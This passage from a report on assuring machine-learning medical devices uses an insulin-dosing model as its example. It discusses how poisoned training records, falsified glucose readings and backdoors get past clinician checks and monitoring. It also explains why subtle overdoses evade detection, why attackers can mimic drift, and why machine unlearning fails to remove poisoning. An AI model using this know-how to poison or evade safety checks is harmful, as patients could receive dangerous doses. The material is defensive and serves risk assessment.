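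The paper acknowledges that explanations can agree with one another even when they all reflect the same faulty model, and that clinicians may rely too heavily on the interface's automatic summaries. No clinicians have tested the interface yet, and the analysis deliberately leaves out data quality. The guidelines are a reasonable starting point for designing a screen, but they provide no evidence that a clinician would catch corrupted data.

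Explanations may be more useful before release. A developer who examines hundreds of X-rays has time to notice that a model keeps marking bone instead of lung, while a doctor who sees one such image during a busy shift may assume it is a quirk. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) used explanations to check whether a model for taking patients off ventilators relied on sensible clinical factors. They concluded that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot assure safety alone.

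### A false reading on the clinician's own screen

Suppose a hospital ward uses the insulin model, and a nurse approves each dose. A patient's true glucose is 5.0 mmol/L, but someone has altered the reading to 15 before it reaches the model and the patient's chart. The model recommends 3.6 units.

A careful nurse checks the recommendation using the hand-written rule, which also gives 3.6 units because the chart also shows 15. The on-screen explanation accurately reports that the model based most of the dose on the high glucose reading. After reviewing the basis of the recommendation, the nurse confirms a potentially fatal dose.

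Looking at the patient may not help either. Someone with a blood glucose of 5.0 mmol/L feels normal, and so do many people at 15. Sweating and confusion would begin only after the insulin had started to work. The FDA recommends that the software warn about a corrupted reading, but it can do so only if something has already detected the corruption.

The nurse and the model have a correlation of 1 for this error, in the sense used earlier for joint failure, so the nurse's check adds nothing. To catch the error, the nurse needs a fact from another source, such as a finger-prick test or a reading of 5.1 taken on another meter ten minutes ago. The same problem can arise without a sensor or an attacker. If a laboratory files one patient's glucose result under another patient's name, the model and the clinician will both use the wrong result, even in software that the FDA does not regulate.

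What the clinician can catch therefore depends on where the corruption entered:

| Error | What the clinician sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The screen drops a decimal point and shows 36 units | A dose ten times too large | Ordinary experience |
| A model trained on altered records recommends 7.2 units at a true glucose of 15 | A correct reading and a doubled dose | A calculation by hand |
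| A biased model reports pneumonia | A plausible diagnosis | The clinician's own diagnosis, made before seeing the model's |
| A false reading of 15 reaches the model and the chart | A high reading and a dose that fits it | A new measurement |

### People do catch gross errors

Clinicians catch dangerous mistakes every day. A nurse who usually gives 3 or 4 units would probably question 36, and a doctor can see that a patient is too swollen for more fluid. Even with the biased model, clinicians in the Jabbour study were right more than 60 per cent of the time. Removing the clinician would make most of these systems more dangerous.

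But a fixed dose limit also stops a dose of 36 units, and unlike a clinician at the end of a night shift, it is not affected by fatigue. If the software already has such a limit, the clinician adds little protection against that error, and the manufacturer should not count both safeguards as though they caught different mistakes. Clinicians add most when they have information that the software lacks, for example that the patient is about to miss a meal.

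The reply is also weaker against tampering. An attacker who wants to harm a patient has good reason to choose 7 units rather than 36, because a clinician is less likely to notice it. A good record of catching gross errors therefore gives the manufacturer little evidence that clinicians would catch deliberate ones.

### What a manufacturer would need to measure

Before claiming credit for the human check, a manufacturer should test it with the people who will use the product, by planting wrong recommendations among correct ones. Jabbour and colleagues provide a good model, because they also measured how clinicians performed alone. The manufacturer would need to record:

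- the share of wrong recommendations that users stop, counted separately for gross errors, subtle errors by the model and false readings that also appear on the user's screen
- what users do instead, since rejecting a dose of 7.2 units helps little if they then give 6
- the share of correct recommendations that users reject
- how these figures change when users are busy, and when wrong recommendations are rare.

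Half of the model-assisted cases in the Jabbour study used the biased model. But on a ward, a nurse might approve a thousand sound doses before seeing a corrupted one, and would probably be less alert by then.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes part of a suitable test for insulin. In ten cases, clinicians chose a dose first without help, then with the model's dose, and finally with the model's dose and a scrambled explanation. Nobody told them the explanation was false. This design can show whether a bad explanation misleads clinicians, but to test whether they catch a corrupted recommendation, a manufacturer would also have to falsify the dose and, in some cases, the glucose reading.

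The test has to be large enough to support the claimed detection rate. Suppose 40 nurses each see one planted overdose and 30 of them stop it. The observed rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 60 to 86 per cent. A cautious manufacturer would claim 60 per cent, which means 40 per cent of overdoses would still get through and the risk would fall by a factor of 2.5. On a risk chart whose probability bands each span a factor of ten, the risk would often stay in the same band.

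Clinicians would have to stop 90 per cent of the relevant errors to move a risk down a full band on such a chart. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the manufacturer would need about 30 planted errors, all caught, to support that figure, and more if the same few nurses saw many of them. If a false reading also appears on the nurse's screen, the manufacturer should claim no credit for the nurse's check unless the procedure requires a separate measurement before the dose. If it does, the manufacturer should test how often nurses take that measurement.

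## Change: keeping assurance valid after release

The tests described so far, including the trial with planted overdoses, give evidence about one version of a system in one setting. The manufacturer keeps relying on that evidence after release. IEC 62304 supports this on the assumption that verified software stays the same until someone makes a controlled change. With a learned model, that assumption can fail in three ways.

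### Drift, retraining and feedback

A model can become dangerous even if its file does not change. Suppose the insulin model learned from patients in whom one unit lowers glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, and doctors then start prescribing a drug that raises this effect to 3.5 mmol/L. At a true glucose of 15 mmol/L, the model still recommends 3.6 units. That dose now lowers glucose by 3.6 × 3.5 = 12.6 mmol/L, so the patient's glucose falls to 2.4 mmol/L instead of 6. No check of the software would reveal this problem, which is called drift. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists several causes of drift, including changes in the input data, in the patients and in how clinicians treat them.

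Retraining can correct drift, but it can also change the model's behaviour in cases the update was not meant to affect. A programmer who corrects one line of code can find and retest the functions that use it, but retraining adjusts all the parameters together, so an update meant for people who exercise at night may alter a child's dose at breakfast. The test score can stay the same even when many answers change. Two versions can each get 97 per cent of 10,000 test cases right but make their 300 errors on different patients, in which case 300 people who used to get the right answer now get a wrong one.

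The third problem is feedback, in which a model's recommendations enter the records used to train its successor. For example, the poisoned model treats insulin as having half its true strength, so it recommends 7.2 units at a glucose of 15 mmol/L. The patient injects the dose, feels ill, eats sugar and ends at 6 mmol/L. If nobody records the sugar, the dose appears to have lowered glucose by 9 mmol/L, or 9 / 7.2 = 1.25 mmol/L per unit, which is the false figure the model had learned. A successor trained on such records would learn the same figure, even if its training data included none of the original poisoned records.

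IMDRF wants manufacturers of adaptive models, which keep learning after release, to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. These loops can also arise in ordinary retraining, whenever the new records come from people who used the old model. The manufacturer therefore needs to record what the model recommended and whether the patient followed it, and to keep collecting some cases in which a clinician chose the dose without seeing the model's recommendation.

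### Version control and signatures

Configuration control for conventional software covers mainly code and settings. For a learned model it has to cover everything that shaped the model's behaviour:

| Item | What an uncontrolled change could do |
|---|---|
| Training records and their labels | Teach the model that insulin is weaker than it is |
| Code that prepares the data | Mix two units of glucose, or mistranslate diagnoses as in the QRISK2 fault |
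| Training program, its settings and its random starting values | Make it impossible to repeat the training and compare results |
| Base model from another supplier | Bring in a backdoor |
| Trained parameters, also called weights | Alter any dose |
| Thresholds and dose limits | Raise the largest dose that the phone will display |
| Test cases and expected answers | Let a dangerous model pass |

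A base model that the product accesses over the internet is the hardest item to control, because the supplier may replace it at any time. IMDRF lists changes in third-party models as a risk after release, and suggests that manufacturers assess a supplier's version history and how often it issues updates.

Each item in the table needs a version number and a way to detect alteration, usually a cryptographic hash, which is a short number calculated from the file. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The manufacturer signs the hash with a private key, and a phone uses the matching public key to check the signature before it loads the model.

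A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, so it would stop anyone who hadn't stolen the key from substituting another model. It doesn't prove anything about how the model acquired its behaviour. If the training set contained 250 poisoned records, the manufacturer would test and sign the resulting model in good faith, and every phone would correctly accept the signature.

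Signing records earlier in the chain helps more. If each hospital signs its records when it exports them, the manufacturer can detect any alteration made between export and training. An insider's alteration before export would still go undetected, because the hospital would sign the altered version.

Signatures also need to be accompanied by a record of the data's history. IMDRF distinguishes data provenance, which records where data came from and what created them, from data lineage, which records how they were transformed and moved over time. With both, a team can trace a wrong dose back to the records behind it. IEC's specification on data management, described earlier, covers part of this record-keeping.

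### The FDA's change control plan

In the United States, a manufacturer may need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would be slow for a model retrained every year. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes an alternative in which the agency reviews future changes in advance as part of the original application. FDA (2025) reissued the guidance under the same title, on 18 August according to the National Law Review. Neither version is binding. The details below follow the December 2024 text, so manufacturers should check them against the reissue.

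A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release each one. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol.

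Hypothetical examples in the guidance show when a manufacturer would need a new submission. One manufacturer retrains a patient monitor under its protocol to miss fewer emergencies, and finds that the model can now predict a patient's deterioration before it begins. Advertising that ability would need a new submission because the plan did not include it. Another retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in its protocol. That also needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the change. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August version of the guidance includes a flowchart for such decisions.

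The FDA wants each new version tested against both the original device and the most recent version, so that small declines do not accumulate. If each update could miss 2 per cent more emergencies than the version before it, the fifth could miss about 10 per cent more than the original. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original keeps the total increase within 2 per cent.

Tampering appears in an appendix, among questions that manufacturers should consider where relevant. One question is what controls would prevent "malicious addition or deletion of data" meant to affect the model's performance. The FDA would see the answer when it reviews the plan but would not normally examine the records behind each later update, so the manufacturer's own controls have to catch any data poisoning after authorisation.

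### One update, from data collection to rollback

Suppose the maker of the insulin model has an authorised plan to retrain it once a year so that fewer patients receive an unsafe dose, meaning one that would take true glucose below 4 mmol/L. The update might go as follows.

1. The company collects new records from its users, each with the model version and whether the patient followed the recommendation. It checks every clinic's signature. A separate group obtains 20,000 test cases from hospitals that supply no training data, where doctors have measured how strongly each patient responds to insulin. The developers cannot see these cases.
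2. Retraining begins when 100,000 new records have arrived. The company stores hashes of the data, code, settings and resulting parameters.
3. The separate group runs the original version, the current version and the retrained candidate on the test cases. The protocol allows no more unsafe doses than the original gave, either in total or in any listed group of patients.

| Patients | Test cases | Unsafe doses, original | Unsafe doses, current | Unsafe doses, candidate |
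|---|---|---|---|---|
| With kidney disease | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| All others | 19,000 | 38 | 34 | 15 |
| Total | 20,000 | 40 | 36 | 40 |

The candidate performs as well as the original overall but far worse for people with kidney disease. Under the FDA's recommendations, the company must record the failure and not release the candidate. It may repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged test file. In this case, the company traces the errors to training records from one clinic, which don't match the clinic's own files. It removes those records, looks for others that the same people could have altered, and retrains the model.

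The second candidate model should be tested on some new cases. Each time developers learn how a model did on a test set, they can fit the next model to that set, even without meaning to. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they use test data more than once.

4. The second candidate passes, and the company sends it first to 5,000 patients while the rest keep the current version. It tells these patients what has changed.
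5. The company watches for severe low glucose. At a normal rate of 2 episodes per 1,000 patients a day, it expects about 70 a week. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 95, so the company has set that as the limit. If it counts 120, the 5,000 phones return to the previous version.

A rollback works only if the manufacturer has kept the previous version and its settings, and if that version still accepts data from current sensors. Allowing rollbacks could also let an attacker reinstall an old version with a known weakness, because its signature is still valid. Phones should therefore refuse older versions unless the manufacturer sends a new signed instruction to go back.

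### Retraining and continuous learning

In the worked update, people tested a fixed candidate before any patient used it. A model that learns continuously changes while patients are using it, so the version in use may not be the one that passed its tests. According to NSF, the post-production clause of ISO/TS 24971-2 treats retraining and continuous learning as separate options with different implications for risk. An annex places full autonomy with continuous learning at the top of a six-level scale.

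NSF considers this clause and the one on planning the most demanding parts of the specification in practice. Where a device's safety depends on monitoring after release, the risk management plan should now define what triggers retraining, when to roll back and how often to check for drift. It should also identify versions of the device, model, training data and test data. The manufacturer has to choose the numbers, so it would have to derive a limit such as 95 low-glucose episodes a week from its own data.

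The IMDRF draft, also meant for manufacturers, covers many of the same topics. It states that it is neither regulation nor guidance. The draft is dated 7 April 2026, and IMDRF took comments on it until 11 July (IMDRF, 2026). In late August, IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled* page still listed the framework as a current work item, and the final text may differ.

One of IMDRF's more useful suggestions is to limit updates to batches to reduce unwanted access to devices in use. If a model learns after release, batches would also let people examine new data before the model learns from them. For a device that can kill, this seems safer than continuous learning. Insulin dosing may need to adapt quickly because insulin sensitivity can change within days. A conventional program could do this by adjusting one visible setting for the patient, within fixed limits, while the learned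 model stayed the same.

The draft also notes that the law makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring, but that the hospital often holds the data. A manufacturer may therefore not learn that a ward has replaced its sensors, or that doctors have begun to overrule the model. IMDRF suggests investigating frequent overruling even when the technical measures look normal.

### Telling drift from tampering

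Monitoring may show that doses have become less accurate without showing why. IMDRF warns that staff may mistake deliberate poisoning for natural drift, or that the damage may stay within the model's performance specification. A few comparisons can narrow down the cause:

| Comparison | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Run a stored set of cases through the installed model | The answers differ from those at release | Someone or something has changed the model or its software |
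| Run the previous and the current version on today's patients | Only the current version does badly | A fault in the new training data or the retraining |
| The same | Both versions do badly | Drift, false readings, or a fault that both versions share |
| Measure a sample of patients again with independent equipment | The recorded readings are wrong | Faulty sensors or false data injection |

The first comparison is easy to run, and its result is clear if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The others need judgement. Drift usually begins with a change that staff can identify, such as a new drug or an update to the sensors' software. Errors that appear suddenly in one group of patients right after an update, with no change in their care, are a stronger sign of poisoning. Accidental mistakes in the new data would look the same, so the team still has to trace the records.

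An attacker could imitate slow drift, and none of these comparisons would reveal a backdoor whose trigger had not yet appeared. Automatic retraining is also risky. The FDA gives observed drift as an example of what can prompt retraining, but if falsified readings caused the apparent drift, retraining would teach the model to treat them as normal, and the alarm would stop. Staff should therefore investigate the cause of drift before they retrain the model.

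### Poisoned records found a year after release

Suppose a hospital discovers that an employee altered 250 records, and that version 4 of the insulin model, released a year ago, was trained on them. To protect patients, the manufacturer can first switch the phones to the hand-written rule, or return them to version 3 if it predates the alterations. Version 3 may have become less accurate since it was replaced, so the dose limit should stay in place. The manufacturer also has to preserve the data, files and logs before anyone cleans them up.

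Next, staff identify the affected versions. Searching each training set for the 250 records can miss some versions. For example, if the company built version 5 by continuing to train version 4 on new data, the poisoned records might not appear in version 5's training set, but the model could still have inherited their effect. Staff also have to check every model that started from an affected one, including those in other products.

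To find affected patients, staff need logs of what each model received and recommended. Without logged inputs, the manufacturer could only warn everybody who had used the product. IMDRF suggests recording inputs, outputs, times, user actions and model versions. With 40,000 patients and three recommendations a day, the logs would gain about 44 million entries a year. Staff can run the logged inputs through the hand-written rule, or later through a clean model, and list the recommendations that differ by more than 0.8 units, enough to move glucose by 2 mmol/L. If one in 5,000 differs by that much, clinicians would have about 8,800 to review from a year of logs. For ordinary updates, the FDA similarly asks whether the manufacturer will rerun past patients' data and tell those patients about any clinically meaningful difference.

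Removing the 250 records and retraining from the beginning would remove their direct effect only if the investigators had found all the poisoned records and the new model did not start from the parameters of versions 4 or 5. A partial removal might be enough, since 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but nobody could rely on it. The team must also deal with the year of records that patients produced while following the poisoned model's advice, because unrecorded sugar could make those records seem to confirm the false estimate of insulin's strength. The retrained model is a new model, so it must pass the full set of tests again, with expected answers that the employee could not have altered.

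Retraining a large model can be expensive. Machine unlearning methods try instead to remove the influence of particular records from a finished model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models they had poisoned. The methods did not reliably remove the effects of the poisoning, even with a generous amount of computing. Further training on clean data is not dependable either, because it weakened the backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues only slowly.

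The partition-and-vote method described earlier reduces the computation needed for exact removal, because the team has to retrain only the models whose groups contained a poisoned record. With 250 models and 20 poisoned records, the team retrains at most 20 models. But if 250 poisoned records fall at random among the 250 groups, about 158 models need retraining, and most of the reduction is lost.

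### Whether privacy rules hinder detection

A hospital may have too few cases to notice a poisoned model. Suppose 20 hospitals each normally see five severe lows a month and now see seven. No single hospital would find that remarkable, but their combined total is 140, which is four standard deviations above the expected 100.

Abtahi and colleagues believe privacy law discourages this kind of comparison. In their most elaborate scenario, a group of people attend clinics with scripted histories, so that false but properly documented visits enter the training data. Privacy rules would then protect the false patients' records as well as the genuine ones. Abtahi and colleagues give this scenario a low confidence rating and know of no precedent.

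Abtahi and colleagues are reasonably concerned that privacy law delays detection, but they have not measured the delay. The 20-hospital example also shows that a first warning may need no identifiable records. Monthly counts for each model version would be enough, although very small counts for a rare disease could still identify someone. Privacy law matters more in the second stage, when investigators have to trace a suspicious record to a real patient and a real visit. Hospitals and manufacturers can agree in advance who may see which data, and for which kinds of alarm.

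Privacy law may favour deleting data early, but an investigator needs the old training records. The FDA's 2024 text cites a rule requiring manufacturers to keep device records for the product's expected life, and for at least two years after release. Before deleting any patient records used in training, the manufacturer should settle whether the rule covers all of them.

### The Bridgend glucose meters

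Investigators who rely on logs also need to know whether anyone has changed them. At the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend, Wales, nurses measured patients' glucose with handheld meters and wrote the results in the notes. The meters also sent their readings to a central database. When the hospital compared the two, it found readings in the notes that were missing from the database. Prosecutors charged several nurses with wilful neglect, alleging they had invented those readings.

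The trial of two of the nurses collapsed at Cardiff Crown Court in 2015 after it emerged that an engineer from the meters' manufacturer had deleted records from the database. The judge excluded the database evidence, and the two nurses were acquitted. Some of their colleagues had already pleaded guilty.

No learned model was involved, but the same dispute could easily arise over one. Suppose a patient dies after an overdose, and the log records that the model recommended 3.6 units and the nurse gave 7.2. The nurse says the screen showed 7.2. The manufacturer controls the log and has an interest in what it contains.

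One protection against deletions is to store with each log entry a hash of the previous one, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. An administrator could recalculate the chain to hide the deletion, so the manufacturer should also send the latest hash every day to a body it doesn't control. This would have exposed the deletions at Bridgend. It would not reveal a reading that never reached the database, for example because a meter failed to send it, but numbering the readings on the meter would show such gaps.

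Staff and patients also need a way to challenge the log. At the time of the Bridgend trial, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. A nurse can rarely produce such evidence alone. Hospitals should therefore require manufacturers, by contract, to let an independent expert examine the complete log, the model version in use and a record of everyone who has had access to either.
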